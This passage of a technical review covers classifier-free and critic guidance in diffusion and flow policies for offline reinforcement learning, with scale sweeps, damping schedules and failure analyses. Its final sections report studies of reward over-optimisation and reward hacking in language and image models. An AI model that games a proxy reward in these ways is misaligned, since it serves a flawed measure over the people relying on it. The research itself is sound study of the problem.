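The same equations can be solved for the sampler that is exact at ρ = 1. Its final variance is σ²/(1 + 2σ²)^ρ, which falls exponentially in the scale where the correct variance falls only like 1/ρ. For σ² = 1 the numbers are:

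| ρ | Tilted policy: movement, variance | Exact term times ρ: movement, variance | Single-sample: movement, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.33 | 1.08, 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.98, 0.11 | 1.28, 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.89, 0.11 | 1.16, 0.012 | 1.21, 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.95, 0.048 | 1.08, 0.00002 | 1.06, 0.000000002 |

At a scale of 10, a policy that should keep a fifth of its original standard deviation is practically deterministic under either approximation. When the critic is accurate and has a single peak, this loses little reward, and a robot may benefit from less jitter. But the policy is far less faithful to the data than its scale implies, so a KL divergence calculated using the tilted policy would be much too low.

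The benefit of drawing more samples grows slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the results with k samples stay within a distance proportional to √(log k) of the results with one. Doubling the correction this bound allows at 8 samples would take 4,096 samples.

They also analyse a related method that runs the rest of the unguided flow, differentiates the reward through the whole run, and adds the gradient to the velocity. This is the "gradient through the whole chain" that had the lowest average in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues. On the Gaussian problem, the mean moves 1 − e^(−πρσ) of the way, so it never overshoots, but the variance shrinks to σ²·e^(−2πρσ). At ρ = σ = 1, 0.2% of the variance is left. Q-Guided Flow also adds to the velocity but leaves out the Jacobian, so neither set of formulas fits it exactly.

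### Choosing between separated routes

The second failure that Dandapanthula and Boffi identify occurs when the data has several clusters, or modes, such as the routes to the left and right of the block. The correct guidance term pulls the sample toward each mode with a strength that grows exponentially with the mode's reward, even from far away. The single-sample estimate uses only one likely clean action, which usually belongs to the mode the sampler is already moving toward, so a mode elsewhere with much higher reward has almost no influence.

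Their theorem uses an extreme case. Two equally likely bell curves lie on either side of zero, and the reward is 0 on the right and −R on the left. The probability of ending on the right is:

- 1/(1 + e^(−ρR)) under the tilted distribution, which approaches 1 as R grows,
- exactly 1/2 with guidance from any finite number of samples,
- 1 − 2^(−n) if one runs the guided sampler n times and keeps the result with the highest reward.

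Guidance fails here because the reward is flat on each side, so its gradient is zero wherever a sample can land and no guidance scale can help. Best-of-n compares reward values and needs no gradient. In simulation, a single guided run ended on the right 50.2% of the time. Taking the best of two runs raised this to 74%, the best of four to 93% and the best of eight to 99.6%.

Any policy that evaluates the critic's gradient at a sampled clean action would have the same problem with a critic that returns 8 everywhere on the left of the block and 6 everywhere on the right. Real critics are rarely that flat. When Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced the step with a smooth bump in one mode, guidance did favour that mode, and selection concentrated the samples there further.

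The theorem also does not cover every shortcut. A network trained to predict the average return of noisy actions, like Diffuser's, can learn that the average rises from 6 to 8 as the noisy action becomes more likely to go left. That average has a slope even though the critic does not. The average-return network and the single-sample estimate therefore give different gradients for a flat reward, although they agree on average for a smooth one. Classifier-free guidance gets its preference from labels and needs no critic gradient either.

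### Damping

Since the single-sample estimate is too strong by a factor of 1 + 2ρv in the Gaussian case, dividing by that factor corrects it. This is the damping schedule that Dandapanthula and Boffi propose:

ρ_t = ρ / (1 + 2ρ·v_t), with v_t = σ²(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²σ²)

For ρ = σ = 1, the scale starts at 1/3, reaches 1/2 halfway through and ends at 1. At a nominal scale of 10, it starts at 0.48, because a strong tilt requires more damping early on. For a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, the damped sampler draws from the correct tilted distribution without extra computation.

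A smaller constant scale cannot do this. At σ² = 1, lowering the scale from 1 to 0.55 would bring the variance to the correct 0.33, but the mean would still move 0.77 of the way to a* instead of 0.67. Changing how much fresh noise the sampler adds does not solve the problem either. The theory assumes a particular noise schedule that makes the finished sample independent of the starting noise. Practical schedules depart from it, so the mean moves too little and too much variance remains. This partly offsets the first bias, but Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that under any such schedule, even the correct guidance term does not produce the exact tilt.

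Outside the Gaussian case, σ has to be tuned. One test of damping used FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter image generator, with single-sample guidance at 5 of its 28 steps. When the reward was the amount of blue in the picture, ordinary guidance removed the orange from a fox's fur, while damped guidance turned the sweater and background blue and left the fox orange. When the reward was brightness inside a circle, ordinary guidance removed a welder to brighten that area, while damped guidance kept the welder.

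The images are striking, but there were only four per condition, and the comparison does not isolate the schedule's effect. In most of these tests, the damped runs had a nominal scale of 100 and σ = 0.1, which by the formula gives a scale of about 33 to 37 for the first 80% of the path. The undamped runs used 50 or 100, and the reduced-scale baseline was usually 50, so some of the improvement may come from weaker guidance. The runs also rescaled every gradient to unit length, so their scales are not directly comparable to those in the theory.

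One FLUX.1 experiment has numbers. The prompt asked for a diner with a neon sign reading ECLIPSE, and the reward came from a second model's probability that the sign was legible. The averages over 20 images per condition, and the estimates for selecting the best of several, were:

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Guided, one sample | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
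| Guided, eight samples | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Guided, damped | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Ordinary guidance lowered the reward it was meant to increase. Damping fixed this, but its lead over no guidance is within the margin of error. With 16 candidates, the four methods are indistinguishable. In this test, the gains came from selecting among candidates, and guidance added almost nothing.

Dandapanthula and Boffi ran no experiments on policies, so we don't know whether damping would raise a robot's return. The formula depends on the spread σ of the logged actions, which for a robot changes from state to state. At ρ = 4, the correct damping divides the early scale by 9 in a state where the operators' actions had σ = 1, but only by 1.08 where they had σ = 0.1. A single tuned σ, as in the image tests, would give the wrong damping in at least one of those states. The 2 in the formula comes from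 the curvature of the reward −(a − a*)², but a learned critic's curvature changes from action to action.

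## How is the scale chosen, and what do sweeps show?

No formula yet gives the best scale for a real task. It depends on the critic's errors, the sampler's distortions and the spread of the logged actions, so researchers find it by trial. They train the policy once, run it at several scales, and keep the scale with the highest average return or success rate. They call this a sweep and the list of scales a grid.

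Frans and colleagues compared CFGRL with several methods that need a new training run for every setting. They used the same critic for every method and tested on nine tasks from OGBench and eight from Robomimic, another collection of simulated manipulation tasks. For CFGRL, they tried scales of 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 on the finished network. They tried four values of β for weighted regression, the training method with exp(βA) weights, and five weights on imitation for flow Q-learning. They trained each network with four random seeds, which determine its starting weights and the order of the training data. One task therefore takes 4 training runs for CFGRL, 16 for weighted regression and 20 for flow Q-learning, at up to four hours per run.

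This saves training time only. Somebody still has to run the policy at every scale and count how often it succeeds.

### A sweep from 1 to 30

Tagle and colleagues published the average score at every scale in their grid for two groups of D4RL tasks. In the locomotion group, three simulated robots have to run forward, with three logs for each robot. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. In the AntMaze group, which has six logs, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal, and the score is the percentage of attempts that get there. They trained with five random seeds per log and ran 20 episodes per seed for locomotion and 50 for the mazes.

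| ρ | Locomotion average | AntMaze average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.8 | 24.6 |
| 5 | 72.0 | 37.9 |
| 10 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| 15 | 73.1 | 68.0 |
| 20 | 71.2 | 67.3 |
| 25 | 69.2 | 61.8 |
| 30 | 68.8 | 57.8 |

Both averages rise and then fall as the guidance scale ρ increases. For locomotion, nearly all the improvement comes between ρ = 1 and 5, and every scale from 5 to 20 scores within two points of the best. The maze average almost triples by ρ = 10, gaining 32 points between 5 and 10, but has dropped 12 points by ρ = 30. Tagle and colleagues attribute the drop above 20 to out-of-distribution actions.

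The grid doesn't include 0, so we can't tell how much a scale of 1 improves on plain imitation. It is also coarse at the low end, where the first step multiplies the scale by five.

The maze average hides large differences between mazes. One of the two logs from the smallest maze scored best at ρ = 1, with 70. If the sweep and the final scores come from the same evaluations, the other five maze tasks must have averaged only about 16 at that scale. The other log from the smallest maze scored best at ρ = 5, with 92. On the same assumption, the four medium and large maze tasks averaged at most 34 at ρ = 5, compared with 72 at their own best scales. Most of the jump in the average between ρ = 5 and ρ = 10 therefore comes from the bigger mazes.

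A likely reason is that a longer route gives the robot more chances to go wrong. A robot that chooses correctly at 90% of turns has only a 12% chance of getting through 20 turns without a mistake, but at 99% its chance rises to 82%. Occasional wrong turns therefore matter far more in a large maze than in a small one, and removing them takes a larger guidance scale.

### One scale for all tasks, or one for each

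The main results in the same paper use a separate scale for each task. This tuning raised the locomotion average from 73.1, at the best single scale, to 75.5, and the maze average from 69.6 to 75.1.

These gains are large enough to change how the method ranks. Diffuser averaged 75.3 on locomotion, above self-weighted guidance's untuned score but just below its tuned one. On the mazes, a diffusion policy that includes Q in its training loss averaged 69.6, the same as self-weighted guidance at its best single scale and more than five points below its tuned score. Most of the competing scores come from those methods' own papers, whose authors did their own tuning, so differences in the table reflect tuning effort as well as method.

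Some of the gain is probably luck. Each maze score comes from 250 attempts, which gives a standard error of about three points at a success rate of 70%. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. If three scales were equally good in each maze, the best score of the three would overstate the real success rate by about two points on average, and with five such scales by about three. The best single scale's score is also inflated, but less so, because averaging over six tasks removes much of the noise. Luck could therefore explain one or two points of the 5.5-point gain. Tagle and colleagues describe no separate set of episodes for choosing the scale. They did avoid another upward bias by evaluating each network at its last training step instead of its best-scoring one.

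The fixed-scale results are encouraging for anyone who can't tune the scale. The best single scale is 15 for locomotion and 10 for the mazes. Using 15 on the mazes lowers their score by only 1.6 points, and using 10 on locomotion lowers its score by only 0.2, even though the two groups of tasks used different expectiles.

Do worse data call for a larger scale? The D4RL locomotion logs allow a rough check. The "medium" log comes from a half-trained policy, "medium-expert" adds episodes from an expert, and "medium-replay" contains everything the half-trained policy did while it was still learning. The selected scales were:

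| Log | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Medium | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Medium-replay | 30 | 10 | 10 |

HalfCheetah fits the idea perfectly. Walker2d fits it only loosely because of a tie, and Hopper doesn't follow the order, although its best log also has its smallest scale. If the scales were ordered randomly, at least one of the three robots would fit perfectly 42% of the time.

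The manipulation tasks show a similar tendency. In a task where a robotic hand turns a pen, the selected scale was 1 for a dataset of human demonstrations and 25 for a dataset that mixes them with a policy's imitations of them. In a simulated kitchen, the selected scale was 10 for the two datasets that contain complete solutions and 15 for the one that doesn't.

I wouldn't put much weight on any single entry, since the locomotion averages are so flat between 5 and 20 that noise could easily shift the selected scale by one or two grid steps. Three of the selected scales are at an end of the grid: 30 for HalfCheetah's medium-replay log, and 1 for both the pen demonstrations and one small-maze log. The best value for those tasks may lie outside the range tested.

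Theory also doesn't settle whether poor data requires a larger guidance scale. Good actions are rare in a poor dataset, so making the policy choose them often takes a larger scale. But poor datasets are often varied, and when actions differ more in advantage, the same increase in scale shifts the policy further toward the better ones.

### CFGRL from 1 to 3

In the goal-reaching version of CFGRL, Frans and colleagues compared a fixed scale of 3 with ρ = 1 on every task. They also tested a two-level version, in which one policy picks an intermediate subgoal and a second picks actions to reach it, with guidance at both levels. Some of the largest changes in success rate, with standard deviations across seeds, were:

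| Task | ρ = 1 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Giant point maze | 4 ± 2 | 30 ± 10 |
| Moving one cube, from camera images | 13 ± 7 | 37 ± 9 |
| Medium humanoid maze, two-level | 23 ± 4 | 64 ± 10 |
| Point maze with teleporters | 46 ± 4 | 41 ± 8 |
| Large point maze, two-level | 75 ± 6 | 57 ± 8 |

The larger scale did better in 32 of the 41 comparisons, worse in 4 and the same in 5. On the 17 tasks without camera images, the average rose from 19% to 24% for the single-level policy and from 28% to 41% for the two-level one. Every task used the same scale, so lucky picks for individual tasks can't have inflated these results.

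Of the four declines, only the one in the large point maze is clearly more than noise. With eight seeds, its 18-point fall is about five standard errors, while the 5-point fall in the teleporter maze is less than two. When a single policy handles the whole task, the result in the large maze is instead a small gain, from 74% to 77%. So whether a scale helps or hurts in a given maze can depend on the policy design.

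Frans and colleagues also swept the scale on those 17 tasks. Success generally rose with the scale but declined past a certain point on some tasks. They found that one network with a switchable label extrapolated better than separate networks for the conditioned and unconditioned predictions, probably because the shared network uses the same internal features for both.

In the CFGRL experiments with a critic, the scale was chosen separately for each task. The paper lists the values tried but not the one selected for each task, so readers can't check whether 3, the largest, was often the best. Some of the averages also hide large differences between seeds. In one large point maze, CFGRL scored 75.0 with a standard deviation of 43.3, which is what three seeds scoring 100 and one scoring 0 would give. Four seeds are too few to tell whether such a failure happens one time in four or one in twenty.

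The sweep probably overstates weighted regression's performance more than CFGRL's. CFGRL trains once and uses the same four networks at all five scales, so a network that happened to train well raises the score at every scale and has little effect on which scale scores best. Weighted regression trains new networks for each β, so a β may score best partly because its networks happened to train well.

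The guidance scale can also be swept at test time outside diffusion. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control*, added classifier-free guidance to PPO, a standard method for learning by trial and error. Their unconditioned policy doesn't take the state as input, so guidance amplifies the state's effect on the choice of action. On two simple tasks with a few discrete actions, such as balancing a pole on a cart, returns kept improving up to a scale of 20. The benefit was largest early in training, when the policy was weak.

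Performance in continuous control was much more sensitive to the scale. Qi and colleagues trained simulated robots at a scale of 1.1 and tested them at scales from 1 to 1.3. A humanoid and a two-legged walker did best between about 1.1 and 1.2, and performance on the harder tasks dropped sharply near 1.3. CFGRL can use a scale of 3 on tasks of similar difficulty, most likely because its two predictions differ much less. Both are conditioned on the state, and their inputs differ only in the label or goal.

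### When every scale needs its own training run

Some methods use guidance to produce training material for a second policy. They lose the convenience of adjusting the scale afterwards.

*Policy-DRIFT* (Mahajan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies guidance to turbulence control. In its simulations, fluid flows along a channel, and a controller reduces friction by blowing or sucking small amounts of fluid through the wall. A flow-matching model generates a state the fluid could reach a moment later, and guidance shifts that state towards a higher reward. The reward is the fraction of drag removed minus the energy the controller uses. Reinforcement learning then trains the controller, a small policy, to steer the fluid to the guided state. The trained controller runs without the generative model, so changing the guidance scale requires training a new controller.

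They trained one for each of four scales and tested it from six starting conditions that they had kept out of training:

| ρ | Drag reduction | Energy spent | Reward (drag reduction − energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.95% | 0.0099 | 0.480 |
| 10 | 47.22% | 0.0155 | 0.457 |
| 20 | 36.58% | 0.0042 | 0.362 |
| 30 | 35.66% | 0.0053 | 0.351 |

Stronger guidance lowered the reward in the last column by more than a quarter, although guidance is meant to raise it. At scales of 20 and 30, the controller removed about as much drag as a classical rule that needs no learning, which removed 35.2%. Mahajan and colleagues describe the trend as a shift towards saving energy at the expense of drag reduction. That fits the two larger scales, but energy use rose between scales of 5 and 10.

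The best scale, ρ = 5, was the smallest one tested, so the peak may be lower. The controller trained on guided targets beat one trained directly on the same reward, which removed 42.9% of the drag, by 6 percentage points. The paper reports no controller trained on unguided targets (ρ = 0), so we can't tell how much of that lead comes from guidance and how much from having a target state to aim for. At ρ = 5, guidance improved the drag reduction of the generated states by only about 3 percentage points.

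The headline figure of 49% is the best result in this sweep, and Mahajan and colleagues measured it on the same six starting conditions they used to pick the scale. The resulting bias is probably small, because there were only four candidates and the top two nearly tied. A bigger uncertainty is how much a second training run at the same scale would differ, since the published spread of 11.7 points at ρ = 5 measures only differences between starting conditions.

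In *Policy-Guided Diffusion*, Jackson, Matthews and colleagues (2024) had earlier used guidance to generate training data. Their diffusion model learns to produce short trajectories like those in the log. The guidance term is the gradient of the log probability that the policy in training would choose the generated actions, so a larger scale produces trajectories closer to what that policy would do. The policy then trains on the synthetic data, and the model later generates a new batch guided by the improved policy.

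Jackson and colleagues compared final returns only for scales of 0 and 1, so their results can't show which scale gives the highest return. With one offline learning algorithm, TD3+BC, the average locomotion score was 41.1 without guidance and 49.5 with it, compared with 44.5 when the algorithm trained on the real log. With another, implicit Q-learning, the three scores were 47.0, 47.9 and 46.9, so guidance made little difference.

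They did sweep the scale for a different measurement, the probability of the generated actions under the policy. This probability rose steadily with the scale for all three policies they tried, including ones very unlike the behaviour policy. Better policies needed a larger scale to make the generated actions as probable as the policy's own samples. They chose ρ = 1 for their later comparisons because it reached that level of probability. Choosing the scale this way requires no test episodes, unlike searching for the highest return.

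### Guidance strength on real robots

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence (2025) applied CFGRL's approach to real two-armed robots that fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces chunks of motor commands by flow matching.

The training procedure has four steps:

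1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. Sometimes an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail.
3. For each logged action, the system compares the predicted progress before the action with the prediction 50 steps later. The difference, after counting the steps used, is the advantage.
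4. The policy trains on all the data, with a short text in its input that labels the advantage as positive or negative. Corrections by operators always count as positive. Training leaves the text out 30% of the time, so the same network also learns the unconditioned policy.

By default in the experiments, the robot receives the positive label at run time, which is guidance at ρ = 1. Amin and colleagues used scales of 1.5 to 2.5 where they found them useful. They report that high scales can push actions to the edges of what the policy has learned and make the robot's motions overly aggressive. They give no success rates by scale, so this finding is based on their observations of the robots.

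Amin and colleagues prefer to adjust the threshold that separates positive from negative advantages. CFGRL sets this threshold at zero, but they set it for each task so that about 30% of the demonstrations count as positive in the first round of training and about 40% of the robot's own attempts do in later rounds. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they raised the threshold until only about 10% of the data counted as positive.

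A stricter threshold for the positive label raises the average advantage, as a larger guidance scale is meant to do. Suppose the advantages in a state follow a normal distribution and a fraction q of the actions gets the positive label. Imitating only those actions raises the average advantage by 0.97 standard deviations at q = 40% and by 1.75 at q = 10%. The KL divergence from the behaviour policy is log(1/q), which rises from 0.9 to 2.3 between those two thresholds. The policy still imitates actions in the data, whereas a scale above 1 extrapolates beyond them. However, each new threshold requires more training, and a very strict one leaves few examples to learn from.

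The complete system more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for espresso and varied laundry, compared with the same model before it practised on the robot. It also roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. These gains come from the combination of new data, better advantage estimates and conditioning, so we can't infer the best guidance scale from them.

A sweep like those on D4RL would be slow here. Assembling a box can take up to ten minutes, so testing seven scales with 50 attempts each could occupy a robot for 58 hours. Even then, at a success rate of 90%, the standard error for each scale would be about four percentage points.

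### Choosing a scale without running the policy

An offline learner is supposed to use only logged data, and choosing the scale by running the policy breaks that rule. If every scale in the D4RL sweep got the full evaluation, each maze task took 1,750 attempts in the simulator, which a learner could use as training data.

Frans and colleagues point out that tuning a training-time penalty in realistic settings requires "a reliable offline evaluation method or validation task". So does tuning a scale at test time. Trying another scale doesn't require retraining the policy, but finding the best one still requires evaluating the candidates. This is less of a problem for the laundry-folding robots, because their training already alternates between practice and learning, and each round of practice can also serve as a test.

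When only logged data is available, the scale cannot be chosen by sampling actions at each scale and keeping the one with the highest average Q under the critic. Even with a perfect critic and sampler, expected Q under the tilted policy never falls as ρ rises, so this method would always favour the largest scale in the grid. With a real critic, it would also favour guidance that exploits the critic's errors, as the noisy-action gradient did for Zhou and colleagues.

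A better estimate requires a new critic for each scale, trained on the log to predict the return of the policy guided at that scale. In the earlier example where the robot repositions before it pushes, such a critic would correctly rank ρ = 1 above ρ = 3, while the original critic ranks them in the reverse order. But the new critic has to estimate the value of actions the guided policy would take, and the log contains few of these at large scales. Its errors are therefore likely to be greatest where the designer needs to know whether the scale is too large. Training a critic for each scale also uses some of the computation that guidance saved.

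Another classical approach reweights the logged episodes. Each episode's weight is the product of π/μ over its actions, so episodes that the guided policy would have been more likely to produce count more. If the ratio is typically 1.2 per step, an episode of 100 steps gets a weight of about 80 million, and a handful of episodes determine the estimate. The calculation also requires the probability of each action under the guided policy, and the formula for the tilted policy gives the wrong probability when the sampler doesn't follow it. This method is only practical for short episodes and small scales.

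An upper limit on the guidance scale is easier to find offline than the best value. A designer can hold out part of the log, measure how probable its actions are under the unguided model, and raise the scale until the guided actions are clearly less probable than almost all of the held-out actions. Past that point, the critic's estimates rest on little data. This test doesn't show whether a smaller scale would earn more reward, and it rules out good actions that happen to be rare.

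Borrowing a scale from a related task is better supported. In the D4RL results, the best single scale for running robots works almost as well in mazes, and vice versa. Zhou and colleagues chose their scales on two tasks per environment, so the other three tasks are a fair test, although the published averages include all five. A scale could also be chosen in a simulator of the real robot, as long as the simulator's rewards and the spread of its logged actions resemble the real ones. A new critic may well need a new scale, as it did for Zhou and colleagues on the cube tasks.

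Finally, a designer may be able to run a few trials on the real robot. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 75% one with reasonable confidence takes about 55 attempts at each scale, and distinguishing 70% from 75% takes about 1,250. With a short pilot, the designer can therefore rule out a scale that is badly wrong, such as ρ = 1 in the larger mazes, but can't tell which of two close values, such as 10 and 15, is better.

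## Why does performance fall when guidance is too strong?

A sweep can show at which scale the return starts to fall, but several different faults produce the same curve:

- The critic overrates a rare action, and guidance makes that action common.
- Guidance produces out-of-distribution actions, for which neither the critic nor the policy has data.
- The sampler distorts the tilted policy, for example by overshooting the best action.
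- Small deviations add up during an episode and carry the robot into states that the operators never reached.
- The policy loses variety and repeats one behaviour even when it fails.

These faults often occur together. Another fault lowered the return of the robot that repositions before it pushes, even with a perfect critic and an exact sampler, because the critic's values were based on the operators making the later choices.

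### One overrated action

In the earlier three-action example, the behaviour policy picks the actions with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the critic rates them 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the critic is right about the first two, but the rarest action is really worth −1. The guided policy depends only on the ratings, so its probabilities and the estimated reward are the same as before. The true reward is not:

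| ρ | Chance of the overrated action | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.46 | −0.33 |

At low scales, guidance mostly moves probability from the action worth 0 to the action worth 1. By ρ = 3, most of the probability has moved to the overrated action. The true reward peaks near ρ = 1.2, and above ρ = 1.9 the robot does worse than if it had just imitated the data. The critic's estimate rises with every increase in scale, so it does not show this decline.

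With a perfect critic, expected Q increases with ρ at a rate equal to the variance of Q. With an imperfect critic, the expected true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true values and the critic's ratings under the guided policy. Raising ρ can therefore improve the true value even when the critic is badly wrong, as long as its ratings are positively correlated with the true values among the actions the policy currently takes. In the example, this holds at ρ = 0, where the policy almost never takes the overrated action, but not at ρ = 2.

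The safe scale depends on the size of the critic's error. If the critic rated the rare action at 1.2 instead of 2, the true reward would peak at about ρ = 4.2. With any rating of 1 or less, the true reward would never fall as ρ increased. With the correct rating of −1, the true reward at ρ = 3 would be 0.67 instead of −0.33.

The fall in performance also depends on the data, because a rare action's rating is more likely to be wrong when the log contains few attempts. If the log contains only 50 attempts from this state, there is a 60% chance that none of them used the rare action, in which case nothing corrects its rating. With 1,000 attempts, about ten would have used it. But an action that the unguided policy rarely produces also takes more guidance to become common. If the policy produced the overrated action one time in a thousand, with the same wrong rating, performance would peak at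 a higher guidance scale, ρ = 2.8.

### When the critic's estimate rises and success falls

In the manipulation tasks from Zhou and colleagues, the noisy-action gradient had higher critic values than best-of-N but fewer successes than Q-Guided Flow. Best-of-N can only choose among actions that the imitation policy produces, so a gradient method that gets a higher critic value has probably found actions that the policy would almost never produce.

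The paper's appendix D tests this by measuring how far each gradient method's actions lay from the best-of-N action and from the nearest logged action, at 256 observations across the 20 tasks, with four seeds. The noisy-action gradient's actions were the furthest away on both measures. Guidance exploited the critic's errors even though the critic used the lower of two networks' estimates to make its values more cautious.

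Part of the poor performance may come from the gradient's direction, which was wrong in the one-dimensional example even though Q was exact. But a wrong direction alone would not explain why critic values were higher than those of best-of-N.

Zhou and colleagues also trained critics on all, half and a quarter of the log while keeping the policy fixed. On some tasks, success rates fell when the critic had less data. When they kept the critic fixed and varied the imitation policy's data in the same way, performance stayed about the same. The critic's coverage therefore seems to matter more than the policy's, at least with logs as large as theirs.

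The same failure occurs in molecule generation. In *Stein Diffusion Guidance* (2025), uncorrected guidance inflated the predicted reward, but the molecules were often unrealistic and scored much lower on drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. Part of the error can arise early in sampling. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) warns that the critic's gradient can be misleading at high noise levels, where even the estimated clean action is still far from plausible.

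Critics also tend to be less accurate about distant goals. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use a toy model of a robot on a line, with a goal T steps to its right and a critic whose error is proportional to the distance. The chance that the critic prefers a step in the wrong direction is

Φ( −√2 / (σ·√(T² + 1)) )

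where σ is the relative error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an error of 10%, the critic prefers the wrong direction 8% of the time when the goal is 10 steps away and 44% of the time when it is 100 steps away. A larger guidance scale can't fix this, because it only makes the robot follow the wrong rating more consistently.

### Aiming for rewards beyond the data

Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Beyond Penalization*, distinguish beneficial from harmful out-of-distribution actions and argue that penalising all of them can suppress useful exploration. However, the log contains little evidence about which actions are beneficial and which are harmful.

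Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, derive a bound on the cost of going there. They condition a diffusion model on a target reward, y, instead of scaling a guidance term, but a higher target also pushes samples away from the data. In their theory, realistic samples have D coordinates but lie in a subspace with only d dimensions, and leaving the subspace can cost reward. A small labelled dataset of size n₂ teaches the model to predict rewards, and a large unlabelled one of size n₁ teaches it what samples look like. The shortfall, which is y minus the true average reward, is at most the sum of three terms:

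1. The error in the learned reward. For high targets, its bound grows in proportion to y and shrinks like 1/√n₂, apart from a logarithm.
2. The diffusion model's error within the subspace. When the spread of the data is known, its bound grows in proportion to y up to about y = d and to y² beyond that. It shrinks only like n₁ to the power −1/6.
3. The reward lost by leaving the subspace.

Once the target y exceeds d, doubling it quadruples the bound on the diffusion error. Offsetting that increase would take 4⁶, or 4,096, times as much unlabelled data. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual shortfall may be much smaller.

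As expected, the average reward in a simulation with d = 16 and D = 64 first rose almost in proportion to the target, then fell as the samples drifted out of the subspace and away from the training distribution.

Yuan and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator. For the true reward, they built a network with a random final layer, which happened to give colourful scenes higher scores. They trained a second network to predict this reward, then generated 100 images for each combination of five guidance levels and five targets. At every guidance level, higher targets raised the predicted reward but also widened the gap between the predicted and the true reward.

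According to *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (2024), the error in the learned reward is often the largest of the three terms. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) proves a guarantee that doesn't require estimating the reward. But the mismatch between the data and the target distribution remains, so removing the critic solves only part of the problem.

### Over-optimisation in language models

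Much of the evidence on over-optimisation comes from language models, where a reward model plays the part of the critic. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and trained smaller proxy models on its judgements. They could then measure both rewards while optimising only the proxy. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they found that the gain in true reward followed

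best-of-N: d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. In both cases the true reward rises, peaks and falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Larger proxy models reached higher peaks.

The rising part of the best-of-N curve, α·d, matches the square-root relation derived earlier for Gaussian actions. In that example √KL is proportional to ρ, so a guided policy that followed the best-of-N curve would lose its entire gain at twice the best scale. Performance in the locomotion sweep from Tagle and colleagues fell more slowly, probably because, with a bounded weight, each further increase in scale changes the policy less.

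Best-of-N sampling shows the same rise and fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), its performance on grade-school mathematics first improved and then worsened as N increased, with several reward models. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) attribute such declines to the winner's curse, in which the highest of many imperfect scores is likely to be an overestimate. Their "hacking threshold" is the point where the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. In the three-action example, this threshold is ρ = 1.2.

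Khalaf and colleagues also list three other patterns: the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. They state a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point whenever it is bounded and non-negative, for a class of methods that includes exponential tilting. The theorem is too broad, as adding a fourth action to the example shows. If the behaviour policy takes this action one time in 100,000, and its true reward and critic score are both 3, the true reward under guidance rises to 0.14, falls to about −0.5 near ρ = 4 and climbs above 1 by ρ = 7. Adding 1 to every reward makes them all non-negative, as the theorem requires, and leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. For exponential tilting, the theorem's conclusion does hold if the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases.

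*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) distinguishes two failures that both lower quality. In over-steering, the output degenerates and the estimated reward also falls, whereas in reward hacking the estimated reward rises. In the paper's experiment, increasing the reward strength from 0.5 to 2 raised the average reward, but the share of wins and ties in GPT-4's comparisons dropped below 40%. In a guided policy, over-steering would suggest a problem with the sampler, and reward hacking a problem with the critic.

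### What closeness to the data can't repair

For the ideal tilted policy, using a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the data is equivalent to setting the guidance scale, because the scale ρ is the reciprocal of the penalty's weight. The penalty is therefore not a separate remedy for a wrong critic. A stronger penalty moves the policy to a higher row of the three-action table but doesn't change any of the rows. A scale of 3 and a penalty weight of 1/3 both give an estimated reward of 1.46 and a true reward of −0.33.

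*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports reward hacking in image models trained with reinforcement learning. A KL penalty for diverging from the original model slowed the growth of the reward, but runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking once they reached comparable rewards. For instance, when the reward checked only whether the requested objects appeared correctly, the models tended to simplify the background or leave it out.

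The comparison is qualitative and concerns training, not guidance at test time. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found something similar in language models, where a KL penalty did not measurably improve the true reward at a given divergence. Liang and colleagues had more success adding a second reward based on human preferences, which kept the backgrounds and delayed the hacking. With enough training, hacking could still dominate.

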